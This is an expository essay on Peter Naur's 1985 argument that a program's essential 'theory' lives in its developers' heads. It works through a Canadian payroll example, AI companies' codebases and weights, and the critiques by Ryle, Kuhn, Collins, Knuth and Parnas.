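# Programming as Theory Building: What Code Is Worth Without Its Authors

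## What is in a codebase, and what does it mean to lose its authors?

Software often stays in use after the team that wrote it has left. Contractors deliver a system and move on, volunteers lose interest, staff retire, and companies lay off the engineers of firms they acquire. Somebody else then has to maintain the code. What does this successor have if they hold every file of the program but cannot speak to any of its developers?

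The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the essential part of a program is an understanding in the heads of the people who build it, contrary to the everyday view that a codebase contains the program. The dispute matters to anyone who buys, inherits or outsources software. It has begun to matter to teams that let AI systems write their code, and to AI companies that worry about the theft of theirs. How much is lost when the builders leave depends on what the files contain and what their successors want to do with them.

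### What the files contain

A codebase is all the source code of a system together with its configuration, tests, build scripts, documents and change history. For example, a Canadian company might have written a payroll program for its own staff and used it for ten years. The source code is the programmers' written instructions for reading the salary, working out tax and pension contributions, and printing the payslip. The configuration holds values that someone can change without touching those instructions, such as the number of pay periods in a year. The tests are small programs that run parts of the payroll program and compare the results with known answers, such as the correct deduction for an employee in Ontario on a certain salary. Build scripts turn the source code into a binary, which a machine can execute. The documents may include a user manual and some design notes, of varying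 age. A version control system keeps the change history, which records every change with its date, its author and usually a line about the reason.

Lawyers have had to draw this boundary carefully. The GNU General Public License, or GPL, is a widely used free-software licence that requires anyone who distributes a program under it to supply the source code too. Kuhn, Williamson and Sandler (2008), in *A Practical Guide to GPL Compliance*, explain what this includes. Version 2 of the licence defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and adds the scripts that control compilation and installation. Version 3 covers everything a recipient needs to generate, install, run and modify the program. Distributors normally don't have to supply the compiler, the tool that translates the source code, but Kuhn and colleagues think they must at least give its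 name, its exact version and a place to get it. They also recommend that companies keep more in their own version control than the licence requires, including engineers' notes.

Their practical test is whether someone "generally skilled with computer systems" could produce a binary similar to the original. This is a modest test, because that person only has to rebuild a program that already exists, and could do so without any idea of why it is structured the way it is.

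### What stays outside

A complete set of files still lacks much of what a program needs to run. The payroll program needs a database of employees' records, a suitable machine, an account at the bank with valid credentials, and perhaps another company's address-checking service. A successor soon notices when one of these is missing, because the program stops with an error.

Other gaps produce no error. Developers settle many questions in conversation, and the files show only the outcome. Developers also remember failed attempts. Perhaps the team once tried to calculate all payslips in parallel, ran into trouble at the year's end and went back to calculating them one by one. If nobody saved the attempt, the version history has no trace of it, and the next team may well repeat it.

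Bennett and Rajlich's *Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2000) lists what a team learns while it builds the first version of a program: the field in which people will use it, the users' requirements, its role in the business, the algorithms, the data formats, the operating environment, and the strengths and weaknesses of the architecture (the program's parts and the connections between them). Some of this can be recovered from the files; for example, a programmer can work out a data format from the code that reads it. A weakness in the architecture is harder to see because it looks like any other code.

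### Running, modifying and extending

"Having" a program can mean being able to run it as it is, to modify it with small, correct changes, or to extend it in new directions while keeping its design sound.

These grades follow Bennett and Rajlich's model of the software life cycle, in which a program goes through initial development, evolution, servicing and phase-out before its owner shuts it down. *Research Software Lifecycles and Stages* defines evolution as the stage when engineers extend what the system does, possibly in major ways, and servicing as the stage when they make minor repairs and simple functional changes. During phase-out they neither extend nor service the system, but the company goes on earning from it for as long as it can. Unlike the stages, which describe the life of a program, the grades describe the abilities of whoever holds it, so one team may be able to extend the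 same files that another can only run.

To run the payroll program, the successor restores the database, obtains the bank credentials, installs the right compiler, builds the binary and checks the first payslips against last month's. This takes competence and patience but no knowledge of tax, and the users work around any known faults.

Then the rules change. In February 2026 British Columbia announced that its lowest income tax rate would rise from 5.06% to 5.60% for all of 2026. By July employers had already deducted tax at the old rate for six months. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Payroll Deductions Formulas* (2026), the official rules for developers of payroll software, therefore prescribes a rate of 6.14% for the rest of the year, so that the two halves average 5.60%. The 6.14% rate applies to programs that use the agency's "Option 1" formulas, which estimate the year's tax afresh from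 each pay period. Programs that use "Option 2", which averages cumulatively over the year, need 5.60% instead.

So the successor must first find out which option the program uses. An employee who earns $50,000, spread evenly over the year, owes $2,800 at the new lowest rate before credits. The first half of the year collected $1,265 of that, and a rate of 6.14% in the second half collects the remaining $1,535. If the successor reads about the new rate in a newspaper and enters 5.60% into an Option 1 program, the second half collects only $1,400. The program reports no error, and every such employee ends the year $135 short, before credits.

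The lowest rate also enters the formulas for three tax credits, one of which applies only to employees who have moved from Quebec. A single edit will do if the original developers stored the rate in one place, but if they typed the number wherever they needed it, the successor has to find each copy. A separate tax reduction for people on low incomes changes in the same month, from $575 to a prorated $805. The prorated figures cover only the last six months of 2026, so they have to be changed again in January. The federal government also intends to lower the basic pension contribution rate from 4.95% to 4.75% that month.

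This is the ordinary work of modifying a program, which Bennett and Rajlich divide into four problems. The engineer has to find the code that corresponds to a request expressed in users' terms, understand enough of the code to make the change accurately, avoid side effects elsewhere, and test the result. That understanding can be partial, so the successor can get the tax rate right without knowing how most of the program works.

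Now suppose that the company opens an office abroad and wants the same program to pay the people there. The whole calculation assumes that employees work in Canada, so this time the programmer can't solve the problem by replacing a number. In the Canada Revenue Agency's formulas, income tax depends partly on contributions to the Canada Pension Plan, because one of the credits counts only the base part of each contribution, which is 4.95/5.95 of the total. Each employee belongs to a province or territory, and the tax year starts in January. A programmer who translated these formulas faithfully will have spread the assumption over dozens of places, and no line in the source states it.

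For such cases Bennett and Rajlich advise engineers to restructure first, gathering the scattered concept into one place without changing the program's behaviour, and only then make the change. To do this, the successor has to decide what payroll is apart from Canadian payroll, which parts of the program all countries can share, and where a third country would go. It would be easier to copy the whole program and edit the copy until it pays the foreign staff correctly, and plenty of companies would do that. But every later change to the common parts then has to be made twice, and the two copies drift apart. The company would have a second program that someone can modify, but it would not have extended the first.

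An edit's grade depends on how much of the program a person has to understand before the change is safe. The length of the edit is a poor guide to this. Replacing 5.06 with 6.14 changes three digits, and a one-line request from the finance department may need a redesign.

### Tacit knowledge

Some of that understanding is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down, or cannot. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can keep her balance without being able to state the rule she follows.

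In software, it matters a great deal whether knowledge is merely unwritten or is hard to write down. Kuhn and colleagues warn companies against the "build guru", the only developer who knows how to assemble the finished product. Some companies reported being unable to determine the exact source code of a product they were selling, in some cases because the guru had quit. A script or a page of instructions would have preserved this knowledge, had anybody asked for one in time. Similarly, a programmer who finds the odd figure of 6.14% in the payroll code in 2030 may take it for a mistake, or for a rate that British Columbia once set by law, and a one-line comment would prevent both misreadings.

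It is less clear how a comment could convey an experienced colleague's sense of which harmless-looking requests will cause trouble. Bennett and Rajlich consider much of a good software architect's knowledge tacit, and they advise caution about attempts to automate it. How much of a team's knowledge can be written down is one of the main disputes about software that has lost its authors.

### An AI company's codebase and its model weights

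An AI company's codebase consists of the same kinds of file as the payroll program, but far more of them. Data preparation code gathers text and other material, filters out what is useless or unwanted, and cuts the rest into the small units that a model processes. Training code feeds these units to a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. This happens on many chips at once. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* mentions that the Chinese company Baidu trained one family of models on more than 5,000 of its own processors. Evaluation code then measures what the model can do and how it behaves. Serving code, also called inference code, runs the finished model for its users. Agent code lets a model use tools, execute programs and work through many steps towards a goal.

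The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a standard definition of open-source software, has a similar inventory for AI. Its Open Source AI Definition lists the code for data processing, training (with the settings the developers used), validation and testing, and inference. It borrows the GPL's idea of the preferred form for making modifications and also assumes a skilled recipient, who should be able to build "a substantially equivalent system". The Initiative finds that code alone is no longer enough for this, and that the recipient also needs the model's parameters and detailed information about the training data.

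All this sits within a lot of infrastructure that has little to do with AI as such, which makes it hard to tell where the codebase ends. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese AI company, lists among its published infrastructure a storage system that supports preparing data, saving partly trained models and serving finished ones. *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*, published in April 2025, explains why the company would not simply publish its serving code. The code began as a copy of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and DeepSeek's engineers had customised it heavily for their own models over more than a year. It also depended on internal tools for managing the company's computers. Outsiders could not practically have used it without significant modifications, and the team lacked the time to maintain it for them.

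Model weights are numbers produced by training, not written by a programmer as source code is. The OSI describes them as learned parameters that overlay the model's architecture to produce an output from a given input. Someone who holds the weights needs only the architecture, the inference code and suitable machines to run the model. In the research organisation RAND's report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that the holder of a frontier model's weights can run it and fine-tune it (train it a little further for some purpose) without doing any research of their own.

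The training code has no such immediate use, because someone must first supply data, pay for computing time and train a model with it. It is valuable because a capable team could use it to build new models. Much of that value comes from what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Some of these take tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be explained aloud in a few sentences. A single training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, but a copy of the codebase captures only the code and perhaps the document.

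The same three grades apply to an AI company's codebase. Running it means repeating a training run with the existing recipe, or serving an existing model. Modifying it might mean moving the training code to a new type of chip. Extending it means building a better model than any the company has built. A thief trying to do these things would face the same problem as the payroll successor, with much more code and money at stake.

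### How code usually changes hands

Most code passes to new people legally rather than through theft, often within a company when one employee leaves and a colleague takes over. Companies also hire others to write or maintain their software. In 2008, Kuhn and colleagues described outsourced development as increasingly common, especially for devices such as wireless routers, whose makers then sold products containing code they had not written. Open-source licences allow anyone to take a program and continue developing it. AI companies also release code this way. Hugging Face cites Mooncake, the serving system that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released to the public.

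Most of the evidence about programs without their authors comes from these lawful transfers, because researchers can observe them and interview the people involved. A lawful successor often has advantages that a thief lacks, such as a handover period, documentation written for newcomers, or a former developer who still answers email.

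## What did Peter Naur argue in 1985?

Peter Naur began with a lawful and friendly handover of a program. The successors had full documentation and could ask the original team for advice, but without that advice they would have spoiled the program. Naur concluded that the documentation had never contained the most important part of the program.

### Who Naur was

Naur came to computing from astronomy. As a research student at Cambridge in 1950, he worked on a program to calculate the movements of minor planets. In 1959 he joined Regnecentralen, a Danish computer laboratory, as a specialist in programming languages. There he edited the report that defined Algol 60, one of the most influential early programming languages. With Jørn Jensen he wrote a compiler for it that ran on a machine with a main memory of about a thousand words. He became Denmark's first professor of computer science in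 1969, according to *Peter Naur a founding father of computer science*, a profile by DIKU, his old department in Copenhagen. Brinch Hansen (2002), in *Nomination of Dr. Peter Naur for the ACM Turing Award*, called his contributions to computing "towering", and Naur won the award, the highest in the field, in 2005.

Despite this background, Naur rejected the view of programming as a branch of mathematics, according to his obituary in Communications of the ACM. He also disliked being associated with the Backus-Naur Form, a standard notation for the grammar of programming languages. As a professor, he studied program development as something people do.

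Naur presented his argument on 28 August 1984 in a keynote address at the Euromicro conference in Copenhagen. The printed version, *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), is nine pages long. In a 2011 interview quoted in *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism* (2012), he still maintained that developing a program means building up an understanding rather than creating text.

### The view he opposed

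Naur uses "programming" to mean all the work of designing a program, building it, and changing it as the world around it changes. He thought most of his colleagues saw this work as producing texts, namely the program and its documentation.

In *A Philosophical Re-Appraisal of Peter Naur's Notion of "Programming as Theory Building"*, Wyssusek (2007) traces this view to a 1968 NATO conference, which introduced the phrase "software engineering" as a deliberate provocation. The phrase implied that software manufacture should have theoretical foundations, as manufacture in older engineering fields did. Naur knew this programme first-hand because he co-edited the conference's report.

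By 1985 Naur thought that comparing programming to manufacturing had done harm by encouraging managers to treat programmers as easily replaced components of a production line, subject to rules of procedure. He found the same attitude in research. A 1982 study had examined many modifications to one large commercial system and closely tracked which parts of the program each one changed. The project employed 500 programmers, but the study did not examine whether it mattered how long they had worked on the system. Yet it mentioned decisions implemented "in the wrong block" and a "philosophy" behind the system. Naur took these remarks as an indirect admission that the programmers shared some understanding that the study could not examine.

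Naur also disputes the expectation that programs should be cheap to change, which comes from the production view's treatment of a program as text that is easy to edit. He points out that people don't expect this of other complicated products. Hardly anyone modifies a car or a television set, and owners of buildings often find it cheaper to demolish and start again. Easy editing would make programs different only if typing were the main expense, and typing is the smallest part of the work when the payroll program's tax rate changes.

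Where flexibility is inexpensive, Naur accepts the common suggestion that developers should build it in from the start, so that the program can handle new circumstances without editing. In general, though, somebody has to decide which circumstances a flexible feature should cover, and then design, build, test and describe it. The company pays for this work up front, and whether it was worth the money depends on future events.

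### The compiler

In the first of Naur's two cases, group A had written a compiler for a programming language L, and it worked very well on computer X. Group B had to write a compiler for L + M, a modest extension of the language, on a different computer, Y, and decided to build on group A's work. Under a contract between the groups, B received the annotated program text, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

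B planned how to add the extensions to the compiler and sent its proposals to A for review. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that the compiler already had for such purposes, although the documentation discussed them at length. B instead wanted to add patches to the compiler that would have "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". A's members saw this instantly and proposed simple solutions entirely within the existing structure, and B ended up with the compiler it wanted.

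Naur gives no technical details, but suppose that the compiler keeps a table with one row for each kind of statement in the language, and that a general routine looks up each statement in the table. Programmers add a new kind of statement by adding a row. A newcomer who doesn't understand what the table is for might instead propose a special check that catches the new statement before it reaches the routine. The compiler would translate the statement correctly, but the table would no longer be a complete list of what the compiler can handle, and after twenty such checks nobody could rely on it.

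Other programmers in B's organisation eventually took over the compiler and kept changing it without guidance from A. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that "amorphous additions of many different kinds" had made it entirely ineffective.

B failed even though it had the relevant information in writing. The essay *Holding A Theory* explains the failure as one of salience, since both groups had the same material but only A knew which parts mattered for the task. This seems right, and it makes the case more interesting than one of poor documentation. It doesn't settle whether B would have done better with a document that led the reader from a likely request to the right facility.

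### The monitoring system

The other case concerns a large system for monitoring industrial production in real time. Its producer adapted every delivery to the customer's sensors and display devices, and each installation had about 200,000 lines of code. A group of the producer's programmers installed the system and diagnosed its faults. They had worked on it full time for several years, beginning while it was being designed.

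When diagnosing faults, these programmers relied almost exclusively on what they already knew and on the annotated program text. Naur reports that they could not conceive of any additional documentation that would be useful to them. Other groups of programmers, who operated the individual installations, had the system's documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff but still regularly ran into difficulties. When they consulted the fault-finders, the cause turned out to be an inadequate understanding of the documentation, which the fault-finders easily cleared up.

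The text was useful here too, since the experts read it constantly. They could use it because of what they already knew.

Both cases are accounts of experience, not experiments. Naur says only that the experience was his own or came from people with first-hand contact. He doesn't identify the organisations or say how many of B's proposals were sound. The compiler whose structure deteriorated had been through ten years of changes, and Naur offers no comparison with a similar compiler that stayed with its authors. Unlike the operators, the monitoring system's experts had been there from the beginning, had spent years on the code, and saw faults from every installation. Any of these differences could account for their skill. Naur concludes fairly cautiously that, "at least with certain kinds of large programs", adapting and correcting the program depends on knowledge held by a group of people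 who work with it closely and continuously.

### What Ryle meant by a theory

Naur borrowed the word "theory" from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle to describe this knowledge. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) distinguishes knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. A witty person can make good jokes and recognise bad ones, but cannot give a recipe for joking. Know-how in this sense also requires noticing and correcting mistakes and learning from the example of others, which a well-regulated clock cannot do even though it keeps good time. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), a study of how software developers experience progress, cites Ryle's example of a mountaineer who crosses icy rocks in a high wind and has to test each step and change plans on the way.

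Ryle argues that a person can exercise such skill without first considering a rule. He uses the name "intellectualist legend" for the view that all such skill consists in following rules, perhaps too quickly for anyone to notice, as if a chef silently recited the recipe before cooking. His main argument against this view is that it leads to a regress. Considering a rule is itself something that a person can do well or badly. If every intelligent act required the person first to consider a rule intelligently, that consideration would require an earlier one, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act.

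Ryle shows that the regress starts in two places. A person must first pick the relevant rule from the thousands they know. Someone about to rescue a drowning person could think of a cooking recipe, but that would be silly. The person must then fit the rule to the situation. Because rules are general, they cannot mention every detail, so a soldier does not become a shrewd commander just by agreeing with Clausewitz.

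For example, the payroll program's authors might have left the instruction "when the province changes its lowest tax rate, enter the new rate". A successor who followed this in July 2026 might well have entered the wrong figure. The authors could have added a second instruction about rates that change mid-year, but the successor would still have had to realise that it applied. Each extra instruction helps, but the reader still needs some sense of when to use it.

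The regress shows that people cannot get all their skill from rules. It does not settle how much of a particular skill someone could usefully write down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, the argument is directed against the idea that practical activities count as intelligent or clever only because some inner act accompanies them.

On Naur's reading of Ryle, someone with know-how can do a thing intelligently, and someone with a theory can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. Naur stresses that theorising need not be grand or abstract, and that people do it when they plan where to put the furniture or how to get across town. So when he says that programmers build a theory, he means that they become able to work on the program well and explain well what they are doing, not that they produce a hypothesis or a set of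 equations.

### Seeing one situation as like another

Naur also drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn to explain why programmers could not write their theory down as a list of rules.

Physics students learn Newton's second law, f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration). Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, calls it a "law-sketch" because physicists rewrite it for each kind of problem. For a falling stone, it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and s is the distance fallen. For a simple pendulum of length l at an angle θ, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). For two weights connected by springs, it becomes a pair of equations. Students cannot tell from f = ma alone what to count as the force in a new situation.

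Students often say that they understood a chapter perfectly but cannot solve the problems at the end. According to Kuhn, they get past this when they see that a problem is like one they have already solved. Scientists make discoveries in the same way. Galileo learned to see that a ball rolling down one slope and up another is like a pendulum. Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's point-sized ones, and Daniel Bernoulli found a way to treat water flowing out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum.

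Group B was like a student who has read the chapter but cannot do the exercises. Naur holds that a programmer asked to change a program must likewise see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and that no rule can settle this. He writes that such similarities "are not, and cannot be, expressed in terms of criteria", any more than the similarities between faces, tunes or the tastes of wine can be.

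This claim is stronger than the one Naur found in Kuhn. Kuhn advised against looking for criteria, "or at least a full set", but he denied that the ability was beyond analysis and mentioned that he was experimenting with a computer program to investigate it. Naur concludes from the absence of criteria that a program's theory cannot be expressed at all. Others dispute this. *Knowledge as Code* (2026), for example, claims that a program's theory is contained mainly in its code.

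### What the holder of a theory can do

Naur names three abilities that go beyond what is in the documents. In *Revisiting Naur's Programming as Theory Building for Enterprise Architecture Modelling*, Barn and Clark read them as tests of whether a programmer has the theory. The abilities are easier to recognise than the theory itself.

First, the programmer can relate the program to the world. They can say which part of the world each part of the text deals with, and where the program deals with any relevant part of the world. A programmer who wrote the payroll program can explain which government rule each odd-looking fraction comes from. They also know what the program leaves out. Most of the world has nothing to do with payroll, and somebody had to decide what to include. Naur thinks that only a person who "understands the whole world" can make that decision, by which he presumably means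 someone with ordinary knowledge of life outside the program.

The programmer can also justify each part of the program. The payroll program's authors, for example, remember why they gave up calculating payslips in parallel. A justification often appeals to a design principle or a measurement of speed. But, as in Ryle's regress, someone had to choose that principle and judge it relevant, so Naur holds that every justification rests finally on the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge.

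Finally, the programmer can respond constructively to a request for a change. Someone who wrote the payroll program and is asked to extend it to staff abroad can see which parts of a foreign payroll resemble the Canadian one and which only appear to. The similarity is between two ways of paying people, and the programmer considers the program text only after recognizing it. Naur even says that in such cases the program changes but the theory does not, because anyone who has the theory must already be prepared for such demands.

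### Why correct changes can still do damage

The theory also explains what happened to group A's compiler over the ten years. Programmers can usually make a requested change in many ways, all correct in the sense that the program then does what the users want. Some extend the program's design naturally, while others are patches added to it. Naur argued that only a person with the theory can tell the difference.

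The same is true of qualities such as simplicity. Calling a program simple means comparing it with other texts that would have produced the same behaviour, and those texts exist only as possibilities in the programmer's mind. A tester can't judge simplicity by checking the payslips, because one restructured program and two diverging copies produce the same payslips. The damage appears later, when the next change takes longer than it should. To prevent it, Naur demands that every modification be "firmly grounded" in the theory, which makes a program's quality depend on who maintains it.

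### Life, death and revival

Because Naur considers the theory an essential part of a program, he suggests describing whether anyone still has it in terms of the program's life, death and revival. A program is alive while a team that has its theory remains in control of it, and in particular of all changes to it. It dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, so its users may not notice until they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team revives the program by rebuilding its theory.

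A program can outlive its first programmers if they pass on their theory of it. Naur says that reading the program text and documentation is not enough, and that newcomers must work closely with people who already have the theory. He compares this to learning to write or play a musical instrument, which pupils do by practising under supervision. An apprentice programmer should handle unusual behaviour and real modifications, and discuss with these colleagues how the program relates to the world and what its limits are.

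Naur states that if nobody is left to learn from, re-establishing a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He then qualifies this claim. The need to revive an entirely dead program will probably be rare, he says, because an organisation would hardly give the job to programmers with no knowledge of the original team's theory. He advises attempting revival only in exceptional situations, knowing that it is "at best costly" and that the new theory may differ from the old one and contradict the program text in places.

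Naur calls recovering a program's theory impossible, but he also warns that trying is costly. He probably means that a new team with only the documents cannot recover the authors' theory but can, with a great deal of effort, build its own around the text they left behind. The claim is contested, and *reading the concept of mind from a software engineering perspective* (2026) mentions many smart people who say that they can recover a program's theory perfectly well.

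Naur's concession about rarity also limits what his strict claim covers. Most successors can call someone who worked on the program, or have at least one colleague who remembers the original work. In lawful business, few teams have the files but no contact with the authors, though a thief might end up in that position.

Naur advises organisations to discard the text of a dead program rather than revive it, and to let the new team solve the problem afresh. He expects this to be more likely to produce a viable program, at no higher cost and possibly a lower one, because fitting a theory to someone else's text is difficult, frustrating and slow. The new programmer feels torn between loyalty to the existing text, with all its obscurities, and a new theory that will most likely differ from the one behind it. Naur offers no figures to support these claims. He also admits that a living program has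 similar problems, because its team inevitably changes over the years and its members differ in competence and background.

### Methods and the status of programmers

Naur drew two further conclusions, which explain why his paper appealed to programmers who were tired of procedures. One is that no method can be the right one for the central work of programming. A method prescribes a sequence of actions that each produce a document, but a theory in a person's mind has no parts or order that match such a sequence. Learning various methods may still be good education, because it shows programmers model solutions and useful techniques. To people who pointed to successful methods, he replied that nobody seemed to have tested one in a controlled experiment. That is a fair complaint, although his own two cases were not controlled experiments either.

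Naur also concluded that employers cannot treat programmers as replaceable parts if the main result of their work is in their heads. He wanted programmers to have permanent positions, a status like that of engineers or lawyers, and an education focused mainly on the talent for forming theories. He left open how far this talent could be taught, but his best suggestion was to have students work on concrete problems under guidance.

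The paper later reached readers well outside universities. A book on agile software development, a movement that favours conversation and frequent revision over detailed plans, reprinted extracts from it in O'Reilly's *Appendix B. Naur, Ehn, Musashi*. The appendix's introduction calls the paper one of the two "most compelling and accurate accounts of software development".

### The argument step by step

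Naur does not set out his argument as a list. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows.

1. People who use a program will want it changed, so changing it is part of programming. This is testable, and Naur takes it as common ground.
2. To change a program well, someone has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. This is testable, for example by watching how programmers with and without this insight handle the same request.
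3. No set of rules or criteria can capture such resemblances. This is philosophical, and rests on Ryle's regress and on Kuhn's account of how scientists learn.
4. What rules cannot capture, program text and documents cannot express either, so the theory exists only in people. This is also philosophical, and Naur gives no separate argument for the step from rules to writing in general.
5. Newcomers acquire the theory by working closely with people who have it, and cannot acquire it by reading alone. This is testable.
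6. Programmers who lack the theory make changes that work but do not fit, and after enough of these the program's structure becomes useless. This is testable, provided that researchers measure the damage by something other than the original team's opinion, such as the cost of later changes.
7. A program is therefore dead once the team with its theory has dissolved, even if it still runs. This is a definition, but it comes with the testable prediction that nobody will then be able to answer demands for change intelligently.
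8. A new team cannot recover the original theory from the documents alone. In its strict form this is philosophical, because it follows from the claim that the theory cannot be expressed. A milder version, that recovery is slow, expensive and prone to error, is testable.
9. The new team should discard the text and start afresh, which will cost no more than revival and is more likely to succeed. This is testable, by comparing what rewrites and revivals have cost and how often each has worked.

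## Could the theory be written down?

When Naur says that documents cannot carry a program's theory, he could mean that the programmers never wrote the theory down. He could mean that recording it would take too much work. Or he could mean that it is inexpressible, so nobody could write it down however long they tried.

Each version calls for a different remedy. If the programmers have not written their theory down, the company can ask them to write more. If that takes too much work, the company can look for easier ways to write and read it. If the theory cannot be expressed, the company can only try to keep the programmers.

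### What Naur's conclusions need

Most of Naur's practical conclusions hold as long as nobody has written the theory down, even if somebody could have. The program still dies when its team dissolves, newcomers still have to work with somebody who knows it, and employers still can't swap one programmer for another.

Naur's advice to discard the text of a dead program depends on the effort involved. If understanding the old program would take a new team more effort than writing another, the team should start again, even if patient readers could eventually recover the whole theory.

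Only Naur's claim that reviving a program is strictly impossible and his lack of interest in notations depend on the theory being impossible to express. Naur writes that because the theory cannot be expressed, "no question of the form of its expression arises". A programmer who believes this has no reason to look for better kinds of document.

### An ability is not a text

Miller argues in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* that a program's theory is inexpressible, so no text, video or other medium can contain it. The argument starts from Ryle's remark that having a theory is like having a pen, because the owner of a pen is in a position to write even when not writing. Similarly, someone who has mastered Euclid's theorems can recite them, but can also use them to solve new problems, answer objections and work out the dimensions of a field. Miller therefore treats a theory as an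 ability, which is distinct from any statement of it.

This seems right, but it proves less than Naur needs. A cookery book doesn't contain the ability to cook either, yet people learn to cook from cookery books. People also learn Euclid's theorems without having worked beside him, though most of them have had a teacher. Program revival depends on whether a new person can gain the ability by reading the files, running the program and practising on it.

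The American computer scientist Donald Knuth thought the theory could be written down. In a passage Miller quotes, Knuth agrees that programming is theory building but calls the claim that revival is impossible an "unproved assertion". He believed better documentation methods could communicate everything maintainers need.

Ryle's regress shows that a text is useless without a skilled reader. It doesn't show that the reader must have learned from the author, so it doesn't settle the question in Naur's favour. A programmer who has worked on five other compilers may bring enough skill to a sixth. The regress also applies to speech, because group B had to interpret group A's spoken advice just as it had to interpret the documentation. If documentation can't pass on a theory, spoken advice alone can't either.

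Naur would answer that apprentices learn by doing the work under supervision. Not all of the correction has to come from the authors, since a bad change to the payroll program may make a test fail. But the program gives no warning when a change works without fitting the design, which was group B's mistake.

Kuhn's account of learning from solved problems also doesn't rule out learning from files, since physics textbooks print their problems. A well-kept change history is a little like a set of exercises with answers, because it pairs requests with the team's solutions. A newcomer could take an old request, design a change and compare it with the team's. This would be slow, and the history might not explain why the team's version was better, but it would give the newcomer practice in seeing what the team saw.

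One possible counterexample comes from a forum discussion, Future of Coding's *reading together* (2025). A participant pointed to Charles Petzold's book *The Annotated Turing*, which reconstructs the machine in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, and assumed that Petzold had worked from texts alone. One counterexample would be enough to refute "strictly impossible", but we can't infer much about large programs from this one. Turing's machine is small, he wrote the paper to explain it, and other people had been writing about it for decades before Petzold.

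### Skilled readers who still needed help

A better reply for Naur's defenders is to grant that a reader brings general skill but insist that judging similarity within a particular program requires working beside the people who know it.

The best evidence for this comes from physics. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that already worked in America. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's work, quotes his finding that no scientist succeeded using written sources alone. The scientists were expert readers with explicit instructions, yet everyone who copied the laser had obtained something crucial through personal contact. Even a scientist who had already built one working laser found it surprisingly difficult to build a second.

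One detail that mattered was the length of an electrical lead at the top of the laser. The early builders didn't necessarily know this, but they made the lead short because they copied existing designs. Programmers who inherit software have an advantage, because copying a codebase copies every such detail exactly. They can run the program without knowing which details matter, but they risk breaking it when they start changing it.

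*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that it is odd to call this tacit *knowledge*, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. The same objection applies to software. The program's authors also lacked some of what a successor lacks, so the successor would not learn it by working beside them.

### Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later concluded that he had been mixing up different things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective.

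Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to be told, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Somatic knowledge depends on the body. A formula gives how sharply a cyclist must turn to stay upright at a given speed. No human can ride by following it, though a robot with fast enough reactions might. Collective knowledge depends on the shared judgements of a community. Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but collective knowledge will remain tacit as far as anyone can foresee.

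He adds that until somebody writes relational knowledge down, it looks and feels like the other kinds, because a newcomer can get it only from a person who has it. He now counts much of what the laser builders knew as relational. This undermines the reply on behalf of Naur. The laser builders would have needed personal contact even if their knowledge was merely unrecorded, so that need can't show that the knowledge was inexpressible.

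Much of a program's theory looks relational, and hardly any of it is somatic. One sentence, for example, would have preserved the payroll team's failed attempt at parallel calculation. Group B's trouble looks like a case of mismatched saliences. *Holding A Theory* argues that if a compiler offers simple ways to add features, its authors should be able to document them in a way that guides the reader.

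Collins illustrates the collective part with a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they cannot judge how much variation in the finished product is acceptable. The payroll team made similar judgements about what counts as an employee, which errors the finance department would forgive and what a tidy program looks like. But accountants and other programmers share most of these standards, so they don't disappear with the team.

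The knowledge that might disappear is that of a team that has become a small community, with a shared sense of what belongs where. Naur's strict claim is most plausible for this knowledge, though it is much less than the whole theory of a program.

Collins also says that people can make relational knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time". An author could write down the answer to any particular question about the payroll program, but not necessarily all the answers before leaving, because nobody knows what a successor will ask. For most of a program's theory, then, the obstacles are the effort of writing it down and the difficulty of predicting what a successor will need.

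### Recording the reasons

In the mid-1980s, around the time of Naur's paper, Parnas and Clements proposed a way to reduce both. In *A Rational Design Process*, they admit that nobody designs software rationally. Customers don't know exactly what they want, programmers discover important details halfway through, and outside events overturn earlier decisions. They advise teams to "fake it" by writing the documents that a perfectly rational process would have produced. Whenever the design changes, the team revises the documents as if it had always intended the new design. Mathematicians do much the same when they publish a polished proof without the muddle that led to it.

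But a successor sometimes needs to know about the muddle. Parnas and Clements therefore record every alternative they rejected and why. The payroll documents would then include the failed attempt at parallel calculation.

Parnas and Clements also explain why good programmers write bad documents. People who describe a system near the end of a project have worked on it for so long that they take the major decisions for granted. They write down the small details they are afraid of forgetting, and newcomers find the result impenetrable. Parnas and Clements call this myopia, and recommend writing each document early and using it as a reference throughout the work, so that the team discovers the gaps itself.

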